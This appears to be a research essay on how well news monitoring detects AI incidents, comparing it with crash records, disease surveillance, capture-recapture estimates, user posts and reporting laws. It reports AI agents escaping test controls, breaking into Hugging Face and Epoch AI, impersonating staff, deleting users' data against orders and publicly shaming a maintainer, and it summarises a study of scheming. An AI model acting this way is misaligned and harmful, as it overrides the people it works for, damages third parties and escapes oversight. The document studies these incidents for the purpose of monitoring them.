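The category that includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it had the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles overall. It would include a case where someone came to harm after relying on a chatbot for emotional support.

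In the United States, 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets discussed deliberate misuse, compared with 36.2% from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing articles, but the two groups often covered different problems. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A detector that used outlets from only one side could miss a whole class of complaints, even if its query included the word "bias".

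These percentages describe what journalists discussed, including predictions, and the study had no separate record of what had happened in each country. South African outlets may write more about economic harm because South Africa has more of it. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected from GDELT, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. A detector that needs the full text would miss articles for the same reasons.

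### Famous developers

Quiet incidents are missing from the news altogether. Well-known companies create a different problem, because their incidents take up too much of what remains.

Suppose a famous developer and an obscure one each have 20 similar incidents in a year. The press covers ten of the famous developer's incidents, averaging 200 articles each, and two of the obscure developer's, averaging ten articles each.

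| Measure | Famous developer | Obscure developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,000 | 20 | 100 to 1 |
| Incidents in the news | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |

Grouping the articles by event removes most of the distortion, but the famous developer still appears to have five times as many incidents. A gap this large seems possible, because the Madison newspapers covered nine of the ten events sponsored by business associations but only one of the 23 sponsored by youth groups or schools.

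Bias explains only part of the difference between real developers. A company with a billion users will probably have more incidents than one with a million, so a fair comparison would also need figures on use.

A spike detector can miss a small incident at a famous developer, because the developer is in the news every day and the extra coverage can fall within the normal variation. Ten articles about an obscure company would stand out clearly, but only if someone had included its name in the search.

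### How one story brings out others

A big story can make journalists, researchers and companies look for similar cases, including old ones. McCarthy and colleagues found that attention to an issue made the press more likely to cover related protests. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were around 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days.

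The same thing probably happened after the Hugging Face breach became public in July 2026. The public learned of the RubyGems activity, the wiki episode, the Gemini hacks and the Medicare breach in September, but all four had begun by the end of June. A chart based on publication dates would show a sudden outbreak in September, even though the event dates cluster in May and June, before the Hugging Face breach.

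The extra attention mostly helps a backstop, because it uncovers incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But it also makes trends harder to read. Using event dates only partly fixes this, because people searching old logs and news archives will probably concentrate on recent months, so similar incidents from 2025 may remain unknown. When attention fades, the number of reported incidents could fall even if agents are escaping as often as before.

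Attention to one kind of incident can also take reporters away from others. While technology reporters were looking for escaped agents in September, they had less time to cover biased credit models.

### Whether developers can shape the coverage

A developer that decides when to announce an incident could choose a day with a lot of other news. Eisensee and Strömberg's results suggest this would reduce coverage, at least on television. They don't show that AI companies do it, and the cases from 2026 offer little evidence either way. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode on a Saturday, when fewer journalists are working, but it was responding to a Reuters story from the day before.

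An incident that a company announces on a busy news day may get little coverage, but this matters less when news monitoring is a backstop, because an analyst who keeps a ledger of disclosures will find the incident there. A victim, a researcher or a journalist, rather than the company, usually determines when an undisclosed incident becomes public.

Framing is a bigger concern, because it affects which incidents people recognise and which words they use for them. If a company describes a break-in as "unexpected network activity during an evaluation", reporters may not see a story in it, and a query for "breach" or "hacked" won't match articles that repeat the company's phrase. If a company lists ten incidents in one long technical document, the press might cover only the most striking one.

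Developers have the most control over how an incident is described when the only evidence is in their own logs, and less when someone else has evidence, as Hugging Face and the researchers who investigated RubyGems did.

### What corrections can and cannot repair

One possible correction is to use lower thresholds for places that get little coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) suggests roughly how much lower they would have to be. It found a 224-fold difference in GDELT articles per recorded conflict event between the most and least covered of 22 countries. Among countries with more than 1,000 conflict events, Iran had 12.12 articles per event and Myanmar had 0.29.

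If AI incidents in the two countries got articles at those rates, a threshold of five articles would catch most incidents in Iran and almost none in Myanmar. Even a threshold of one article would miss most incidents in Myanmar. If articles appeared independently, about 75% of incidents there would have none, and the real share would be higher because articles tend to come in groups. A threshold of one would also produce an alarm for every stray article that matched the query.

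Adding local and trade publications helps more, because it brings in articles the detector would otherwise miss. Oliver notes that coverage is generally more complete the closer a newspaper is to the event, and recommends combining many local papers and checking them against other sources. Language need not be a serious obstacle. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, a language model with English instructions recognised relevant French and Spanish articles at least as accurately as English ones.

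But local papers miss events too. Madison's two dailies covered only 32% of the events in the police records, even though all of them happened in the city. Local journalists can also come under pressure. Oliver cites Guatemala, where the government intimidated the press at the height of its campaign of terror. A trade publication that depends on AI companies for advertising and interviews could face similar, though much milder, pressure.

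Weighting tries to correct the totals instead. If a certain kind of incident has a 10% chance of reaching the news, each one that does counts as ten. For the biased credit models, with a 0.12% chance, each would count as 833. If there were really 1,000 of them, this would give the right answer on average but would be useless in any particular year:

| Credit-model incidents in the database | Probability | Weighted estimate |
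|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 833 |
| 2 | 22% | 1,667 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 2,500 or more |

The weight would also be uncertain. If the true chance were 0.24%, the weight should be 417 instead of 833, and nobody can estimate that chance from the news alone. Weights calculated in one year may be wrong the next, as the Washington protests show.

Weighting works better for common, well-documented kinds of incident, such as driverless-car crashes that companies must report to a regulator. Comparing the regulator's list with the news would show what share of these crashes the press covers. But a news detector is less useful here because the regulator already has the list.

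Even an accurate weight corrects only a total. A financial regulator might conclude from the corrected total that about 1,000 credit models are biased and that it should start inspecting lenders, but the total would not show which lenders to inspect.

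## Measuring how many incidents news monitoring misses

Recall is the share of relevant events that a method finds. Calculating it requires a record of the events the method missed, and nobody has one for most AI incidents. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because the law requires companies to report every collision, including those that get no news coverage. News monitoring has a longer history in infectious disease. Health agencies have watched online news for outbreaks since the 1990s, and several studies have checked the results against official records.

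Official records are also incomplete. For example, Cruise did not mention in its report to the federal road-safety regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Recall measured against these records is therefore the share of recorded events that news monitoring detects, and it may detect a smaller share of all events.

### Driverless-car collisions in California

Companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which depends mainly on news coverage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database listed 0 to 4 incidents a month and the DMV reports listed 0 to 22 collisions a month.

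The paper has two small inconsistencies. It counts this period as 85 months, although it is 74, and it states that every month had at least one reported collision. Neither affects the main result, that the two series have very little in common.

The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation, about 1.5%, is the share of the variation in one series that the other can account for.

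News coverage might arrive late, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database running two months behind the DMV. Over 74 months, a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, and choosing the highest of 13 correlations makes a fairly high value more likely by chance.

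Next, they sorted each month in each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

`kappa = (0.153 - 0.097) / (1 - 0.097) = 0.062`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so knowing the phase in the database barely helped in guessing the phase on the roads.

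Finally, a program looked for change points, the dates when the average level of a series shifted. It found five in the DMV's collisions and three in the database. Only two dates appeared in both, February 2021 and November 2024. All the dates are multiples of five months apart, which suggests that the program tested only every fifth month. With about 14 possible dates, at least two of the database's three would match by chance roughly a quarter of the time, so the matches may be a coincidence.

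One of the missed changes came in August 2023, shortly before Cruise's suspension that October. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the level of driverless-car incidents in the database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than before it. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage.

### Small numbers and mismatched records

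These results are poor partly because the database has so few incidents. If California averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each had the same 6% chance of entering the database, the database would gain an average of 0.6 incidents a month, close to the real average of 0.62. It would be an unbiased sample, but its expected correlation with the monthly collisions would be only about 0.37. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower, so bias may also contribute, but small numbers alone could explain most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1.

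The kappa has a similar ceiling. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the DMV series. The two series could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months, which would give a kappa of about 0.40.

The records also differ in scope. California's cover collisions in the state, while the database covers several jurisdictions and includes incidents that are not collisions. Its incidents include the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona, complaints that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a case in which the Waze app directed drivers towards wildfires, so even a perfect detector of Californian collisions would not have matched the database's list.

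Most of the reported collisions were probably minor, because the duty to report applies to any collision, however slight. The comparison includes no data on severity. News coverage could miss nearly all the minor collisions and still include every serious injury, which would be good enough for most purposes.

The counts give a rough upper limit on recall. The researchers had 793 collision reports and 75 database incidents. Even if each of the 75 incidents were a different collision on the DMV's list, the database would include fewer than 10% of the reported collisions. The real share must be lower, though nobody has matched the two lists event by event.

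That limit applies only to the database. Newspapers may have covered many collisions that nobody submitted to it, so a count of daily articles could have higher recall. The count could also have lower recall, because a collision that gets two short articles can enter the database but would never set off an alarm.

Abraham and colleagues did better when they read the database's reports than when they counted them. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and identified three moments when risk on California's roads changed: Waymo's first incident there in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. However, they already knew the industry's history, so this is weak evidence that readers without that knowledge could do the same.

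### A direct test of article-count alarms

Nobody seems to have tested article-count alarms against California's records, but the data exist. A test could work like this:

1. Choose the query and threshold in advance, using only earlier coverage. The query might combine the names of companies with test permits and words such as "crash", "collision" and "injured".
2. Run them unchanged on several years of daily counts from GDELT or Media Cloud.
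3. Read the articles behind each alarm and match them to a collision report by date, place and company.
4. Calculate recall separately for collisions with and without injuries, along with precision and the number of days between each alarm and the company's report.

Step 3 is essential. With 10 collisions a month, about 90% of days have at least one collision in the week before them. If the test checked only the dates, a program that raised alarms at random would therefore seem to have a precision of about 90%.

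Federal crash reports could help with step 4 by supplying the severity of each collision. The test would still cover only events that companies had to disclose and that usually happened on a public street. News monitoring would probably catch a far smaller share of intrusions that left traces only in server logs.

### Bird flu alerts and official notifications

Researchers have tested news alerts much more thoroughly in disease surveillance. Three of the best-known systems are ProMED (the mailing list that Collier used as a benchmark), Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), and HealthMap, which began at Harvard. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, GPHIN used both software and human analysts and took news in nine languages from commercial services, while HealthMap was automatic and used sources such as Google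 News.

*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) tested seven systems, including these three, on 29 officially reported H5N1 bird flu events from March 2010. Countries must report human cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) and animal outbreaks to the World Organisation for Animal Health. A system got credit only if it found an event before the relevant organisation published it.

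| | Each system alone | All systems pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, using the alerts collected that month | 31–38% | 72% |
| Recall, searching afterwards for each known event | 38–72% | 93% |
| Precision | 3–24% | 3% |
| Average lead over official publication | 2.2–7.8 days | 10.2 days |

The first and third rows leave out GPHIN because the researchers could not extract its data in a usable form. In the later search, GPHIN found 41% of events, ProMED 48% and HealthMap 62%. Barboza and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the systems, because the systems differ in design and the test covered one disease for one month.

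Pooling the systems helped because they found different events. Six of the 29 events appeared in only one system before the official announcement, and only two appeared in all seven. Using GDELT and Media Cloud together may likewise catch incidents that one of them would miss, although the disease systems also differed in their languages, sources and use of human analysts.

A test that searches old news for known AI breakouts will probably give a recall closer to the second row than to the first. Someone who already knows that a farm had bird flu can search for that farm, but an analyst at the time had to recognise the event among all the other alerts. The difference between the two rows somewhat overstates the benefit of hindsight, because the first row excludes alerts from before 1 March.

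Precision was low partly because the researchers counted duplicates and late alerts as failures. Even so, the seven systems produced 1,154 alerts in a month, or 37 a day, for a single disease with an unmistakable name.

### Counting reports of seasonal flu

A single report was enough in the bird flu test, but *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) tested something closer to an article-count alarm. The researchers used a program to find sudden changes in the weekly number of flu reports in 24 countries, then compared the results with laboratory-confirmed flu cases. The reports came from HealthMap and from Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led system launched in 2017 that combines several older ones.

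HealthMap and EIOS detected 175 of 238 flu outbreaks, a recall of 73.5%, but they detected only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks of the start. The researchers chose two weeks because official flu figures usually take longer than that to appear, so a later alarm would give health agencies little new information. HealthMap detected no outbreaks within two weeks in 12 of the 24 countries, and EIOS detected none in 19.

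A live detector might have done worse, because the program analysed each complete series and could use reports from the weeks after an outbreak began to identify when the rise started.

Ganser and colleagues point out that flu is a hard case for news monitoring, because it comes back every year and an ordinary outbreak is barely newsworthy. News alerts have done better with rarer and more frightening diseases. AI incidents include both kinds. In 2026, when breakouts were new, a breakout resembled bird flu. A chatbot giving bad medical advice is more like seasonal flu, and counting articles is a slow way to notice that such advice has become more common.

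HealthMap generally had higher recall in countries with more reports and higher levels of development. It collected few reports in 12 countries where it did not search in the official language.

### What more sources add

In July 2023, Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, ran a two-week trial to measure the effect of screening more sources (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026, *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*). Staff screened articles in EIOS from 56 selected sources as usual, while an evaluator screened more than 1,000 sources.

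| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Relevant events covered on the day of screening, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Relevant events per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger set required about 31 times as much reading to find one more event, but it picked up events a median of half a day sooner. Neither set covered the other four events on the day of screening. The team learned of those through restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early-warning system for health authorities, and three of them later appeared in the larger set.

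The true recall was probably lower than 75% or 80%, because the 20 events were ones the team itself had reported and Martín-Sánchez and colleagues had no complete list to compare against. They also found that 21 of the 56 selected sources had stopped supplying articles, apparently without the team noticing. A panel of trade publications used to detect AI incidents could lose sources in the same way, so someone should regularly check that each one still supplies articles.

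Lead times look impressive in some evaluations because they cover only the events that were detected early. South Korea's disease agency used EIOS from June to October 2023 and identified 425 events in 99,945 articles. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them, so the average covers less than 2% of the events.

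Where official reporting is weaker, news can contribute much more. *West African Policy Dialogue* reports that EIOS is the first source of information for about half of all public health events in WHO's African region. AI incident reporting in 2026 arguably resembles reporting in that region more than in Germany, because the laws requiring it are so narrow.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from Google searches. Its failure is a warning for any detector that relies on attention, whether measured by searches or by news articles.

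To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers tested 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best matched American doctors' records of flu-like illness from 2003 to 2007. The service went live in November 2008. Six months later it missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) calculated that the service's estimate of the extra illness nationwide was 3% of what doctors recorded.

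Google revised the model that September. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model was wrong in the opposite direction, estimating 2.7 times as much extra illness as doctors recorded. Its estimates also peaked three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

The original model was trained on ordinary winter flu, but the pandemic began in spring and affected younger people. Heavy news coverage may have caused the later overestimate by making healthy people search for flu. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, gives that explanation, but Olson and colleagues are less certain because Google never published the search terms.

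A news detector whose query and threshold are based on the breakouts of summer 2026 may miss an incident of another kind. It may also count a wave of commentary about AI risk as a wave of incidents.

News coverage of swine flu was a poor guide to the number of cases. *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years* found that coverage rose to 12 times its usual level in spring 2009, when the disease was new, but was much lower during the second peak in cases. A local study, *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance*, found that media reports and Google's flu estimates both surged that spring without any rise in flu cases. The twentieth AI breakout may likewise get far less coverage than the first, even if it does more damage, in which case a threshold based on coverage of the Hugging Face breach would be too high.

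Google Flu Trends also shows how misleading a correlation can be. During the spring wave that it missed, its weekly estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the national figures. They rose and fell at the right times but were far too low. A team from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had relied on such correlations when it judged that the original model performed well (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). A test of an AI detector should therefore count the incidents it found and missed rather than rely on correlation alone.

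### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

News alerts work for disease outbreaks largely because people see the signs. Doctors and nurses notice an unusual cluster of cases, or farmers find dead birds. A local paper can report this before a laboratory confirms the cause, so news reports can appear days before official notification.

Recall figures from bird flu are a more reasonable guide to driverless-car crashes than to breakouts. Passers-by can see both the crash and the car, but a breakout may have no witnesses. The staff of Australia's Medicare portal apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to them almost three months later. Even someone who notices an intrusion may be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible, whereas a doctor who suspects bird flu can send a sample to a laboratory.

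Outbreaks also last longer than AI incidents. Flu spreads for weeks, so a detector that misses the first reports can still catch later ones, which is how HealthMap and EIOS eventually found almost three-quarters of the outbreaks. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. If a short intrusion produces only one article in a trade publication, a detector that misses it will have no later rise in reports to catch.

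The lead times from disease monitoring probably won't apply to AI incidents either. A disease notification has to pass from a clinic to a national authority and then to an international organisation, which gives the press days to report first. A developer can publish a statement within hours of a reporter's call, as Google did with the Gemini hacks. The bird flu systems had a pooled average lead of 10.2 days, but only one of the six AI cases from 2026 had a possible lead of more than a day.

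Health agencies supplement news monitoring with direct reports. *Global public health intelligence*, which covers WHO's working methods, describes dedicated email accounts that partners and WHO staff use to report threats. WHO can then compare these reports with the news. Outsiders monitoring AI incidents usually have no such contacts in the companies or among their victims.

Other findings should apply to AI with few changes. Combining different systems raises recall, adding similar sources to one system soon stops helping, and duplicates take up much of an analyst's time. Reading individual reports also seems to work better than waiting for their number to rise, at least for rare events.

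### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

All the recall figures so far depend on an official record. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to estimate the size of animal populations, by marking the animals they caught and counting how many marked ones turned up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 100 AI incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list found 40 of the first list's 100, so it seems to find 40% of incidents. If its 80 incidents are 40% of the total, there must be 200:

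`total = 100 × 80 / 40 = 200`

The two lists together contain 140 different incidents, and an estimated 60 more are on neither, for a total of 200. The first list's recall is 50% and the second's is 40%. The 95% range for the total, accounting only for chance, is about 166 to 231. If the lists were a tenth as long, the estimated total would be 20, with a range from the 14 incidents already known to about 27.

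The calculation also assumes that incidents on both lists are matched correctly. If differences in wording left 10 of the 40 shared incidents unmatched, the overlap would appear to be 30 and the estimate would rise to 267. The OECD's monitor split the Hugging Face breach into at least ten entries, so its duplicates would need to be carefully merged first.

The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Two lists that both rely on news violate this assumption. Suppose there were 500 incidents and only 200 reached the news. One list includes half of those 200, and the other independently includes 40%. The lists have 100 and 80 incidents and share 40, as before, so the estimate is again 200 and misses the 300 incidents that never reached the news.

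Such lists may give an estimate even lower than 200, because big stories tend to appear on both. Suppose 50 of the 200 incidents in the news were big stories, and the first list includes 45 of them and the second includes 40. The rest of each list is drawn at random from the 150 smaller stories. The lists would then share about 51 incidents instead of 40, and the estimate would fall to 158, which is too low even as a count of incidents in the news.

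A study of animal disease shows how much an independent list can change the estimate of missed events. *Sensitivity of an international notification system for wildlife diseases* (Fanelli, Awada and colleagues, 2022) estimated how often countries in Europe and North America officially reported tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in hares and rabbits. The official record had 84 events from 2014 to 2019, where an event was one country having the disease in one year.

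| Lists used | Different events found | Estimated total | Recall of the official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official record, ProMED and EIOS | 88 | 93 | 90% |
| The same three and scientific papers | 94 | 120 | 70% |

ProMED and EIOS matched perfectly and were in effect one list, which is unsurprising because EIOS takes in ProMED's reports. The scientific papers added only six new events, but they overlapped much less with the other sources, which implied that many more events were missing from all four.

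Fanelli and colleagues used a version of the method that can allow for dependence between pairs of lists. This reduces the problem, but the estimate then varies with which pairs the researchers treat as dependent. Another version of their model fitted the data nearly as well and gave a total of about 156, which would lower the official record's recall to 54%.

For AI incidents, the obvious two lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both depend on news, so comparing them could at best give an estimate of how many incidents made the news but are missing from both lists, not how many never made the news.

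Comparing the news with developers' own disclosures does not solve the problem, because the press covers what developers announce. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, developers disclosed 70, the press covered 68 and 65 were on both lists. Capture-recapture would put the total at

`70 × 68 / 65 = 73`

The two lists already contain 73 different incidents, so the estimate implies that none are missing, but 27 are. A better second list would come from people who find incidents without reading the news or the developers' statements, such as security teams that search their own server logs.

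## Other ways to find unreported incidents

News coverage of an incident doesn't rise until somebody makes the incident public. Before that, the only people who know may be the user whose agent misbehaved, the company it broke into or the developer's staff. They can all report what they know without going to the press, and a court or a law can sometimes require them to disclose it.

### Transcripts that users share

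People who use AI agents often post a screenshot when something strange happens. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched for such posts on X (formerly Twitter). The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, where an AI system hides what it is doing while it works towards something its user or developer did not want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. Many of these cases harmed nobody, so their definition of "incident" is wider than the OECD's.

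The search had four stages:

1. Collection. A program gathered posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950 between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.
2. Screening. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. This left 183,420. The paper's headline figure for "transcripts" refers to these posts, whether or not their evidence was credible.
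3. Scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including the text in its images, and gave it a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence for which a mundane explanation, such as a simple error, was less plausible than a scheming-related one. Only 895 posts reached it.
4. Removing duplicates. The 895 posts described 698 different incidents.

Most of the incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5. Thirty scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, which is widely used free software, and then published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

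To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.70. The model's agreement with their consensus was good, at 0.77. However, the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas credible posts were very rare in the real data. If the model wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the posts it should have rejected, it would have made about 180 mistakes, a fifth of the 895.

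Duplicate posts were a problem, as duplicate articles are in news coverage. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This sometimes combined unrelated incidents, and a manual check separated six cases in which Claude had deleted data.

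### Incidents rose faster than discussion

The number of incidents rose almost fivefold between the first and last months of the study. To find out whether people were simply talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two broader measures:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
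| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Different incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If incidents had grown only 1.7-fold, as the posts that passed screening did, there would have been about 110 in the last month instead of 319. So a general rise in interest is not enough to explain the increase. A constant error rate in the scoring is not enough either, because the number of mistakes would also have grown only 1.7-fold.

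The comparison does not rule out greater use of agents as the cause of the increase. Several new coding models came out during the study, as did OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. If people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks by the end, the models could have misbehaved at the same rate throughout. Testing this would require usage figures, which the study did not have.

People may also have become more willing to post good evidence. About 99.5% of the posts that passed screening scored below 5, so their growth is weak evidence of how often people with a convincing screenshot shared it. The matplotlib story spread in mid-February, early in the last month, and could have encouraged others to post similar cases.

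The comparison may also overcorrect. If some of the 1.7-fold growth in posts was a reaction to agents misbehaving more often, dividing by that growth removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. If the method stayed the same, June's count was well below the 319 for February and March, so the rise has not been steady.

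### What posts find that news misses

Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticize monitors that rely on news because journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, and so don't cover most cases of a coding agent ignoring its instructions. They also say that databases can take days, weeks or months to add an incident, while an emergency response might need the information within hours.

The first criticism is well supported. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found, though part of this gap must come from its narrower definition of an incident. When news outlets reported the Observatory's July figures, the OECD's monitor recorded the 300 incidents on 29 August as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

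The speed advantage is less certain. The researchers suggest that a live system could flag a post within minutes, but their study measured how many incidents the posts contained, not how quickly an analyst could confirm one.

X's users include many technology professionals, so posts there over-represent coding agents and under-represent AI in hospitals and schools. Employees may be unable to share confidential transcripts. Screenshots can also be fake, although links to shared chats are much harder to forge.

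Scheming can also be hard to tell from incompetence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with early attempts to teach apes language, and argues that neither was rigorous enough to support strong claims. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions might explain their most harmful cases, such as one in which Claude deleted a company's entire live system and two and a half years of student work. The distinction matters less when looking for unreported incidents, because the deletion is an incident whatever caused it.

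A more serious gap is that nobody posts screenshots from a developer's confidential tests, where most of the breakouts of 2026 began. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes searching for scheming both when developers use their models internally and when customers use them. Outsiders would need the developer's help to do that.

### Notices from affected parties

An organisation that an agent breaks into has its own logs and its own reasons to disclose the break-in. Hugging Face, for example, published its account before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

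*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a smaller case from October. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for the answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one.

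Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day, though no law required it. Neely thinks each felt pressure to publish mainly because it was certain the other would. That pressure exists only if the victim knows about the attack and is willing to discuss it. Australia's Medicare staff had apparently noticed nothing, and none of the three companies Gemini broke into had spoken publicly before *The Wall Street Journal*'s story.

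Users and victims may be the only source of information about some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that independent reporting is urgent for open models, which anyone can download and run. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. The developer of an open model usually can't see what people do with their copies, so a legal duty to report would not help the developer discover an attack like this.

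Sidhu and colleagues make a similar point about harms spread thinly over many people, which a developer may learn about only through complaints. Victims need somewhere to send those complaints. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a reporting system open to the public and an independent agency to investigate serious cases. A central system could also help connect related incidents, since five organisations could each report a strange intrusion without knowing that the same agent was behind all of them.

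### Insiders

Employees can reveal incidents that a developer knows about but has not disclosed. In the wiki episode, for example, OpenAI staff told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

Legal protection makes reporting an incident less risky for employees. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report certain dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. But the danger has to involve a catastrophic risk, and most of the breakouts of 2026 were far less serious than that. An employee who reported one might have to rely on other employment laws. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a journalist instead of the authorities.

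Insiders also can't report incidents that none of them have noticed. Anthropic didn't notice the false police tip for two months, and even perfect whistleblower protection would not have exposed it during that time.

### Court records

A lawsuit produces a dated public document that names a defendant and describes what happened. The court can also order the company to hand over internal records, which no journalist can do. The law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) predicts that legal responsibility for autonomous attacks will stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the AI, so victims should usually have someone to sue.

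However, many victims won't sue. A small company that lost little money may decide that a case isn't worth the cost, and others may settle privately before filing. The forum post *On using crises to shift political will for AI* speculates, though, that most institutions would have sued OpenAI if its agents had hacked them, and it treats Hugging Face as an exception.

Lawsuits are slow, and a complaint gives only one side's allegations. They are most useful for finding serious harm to individuals, such as deaths that families blame on a chatbot. Criminal cases can also expose false reports. Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report about a crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, though the public already knew about the dragging by then.

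### Reporting duties that cover near misses and tests

The remaining option is to require developers to report more. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that policymakers:

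- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of tracing agents;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting early and candidly;
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons with the industry.

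The first two would make the most difference. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses during training and testing could have alerted a regulator in time.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the existing state laws are a poor substitute. A report is meant to start an investigation, but under those laws a company may need a long investigation to decide whether a breakout that injured nobody counts as deception. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in an area such as hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure.

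Better tracing would help identify the developer when news coverage of an incident doesn't name one. For example, an agent could attach a signed identifier to each request it sends, so that a victim could look up who was running the agent. This would work well for agents that use the wrong website by mistake, as in the visa applications. An agent that has escaped its controls or is using stolen credentials might omit the identifier, so developers would also need to keep records of the outside systems their agents contact.

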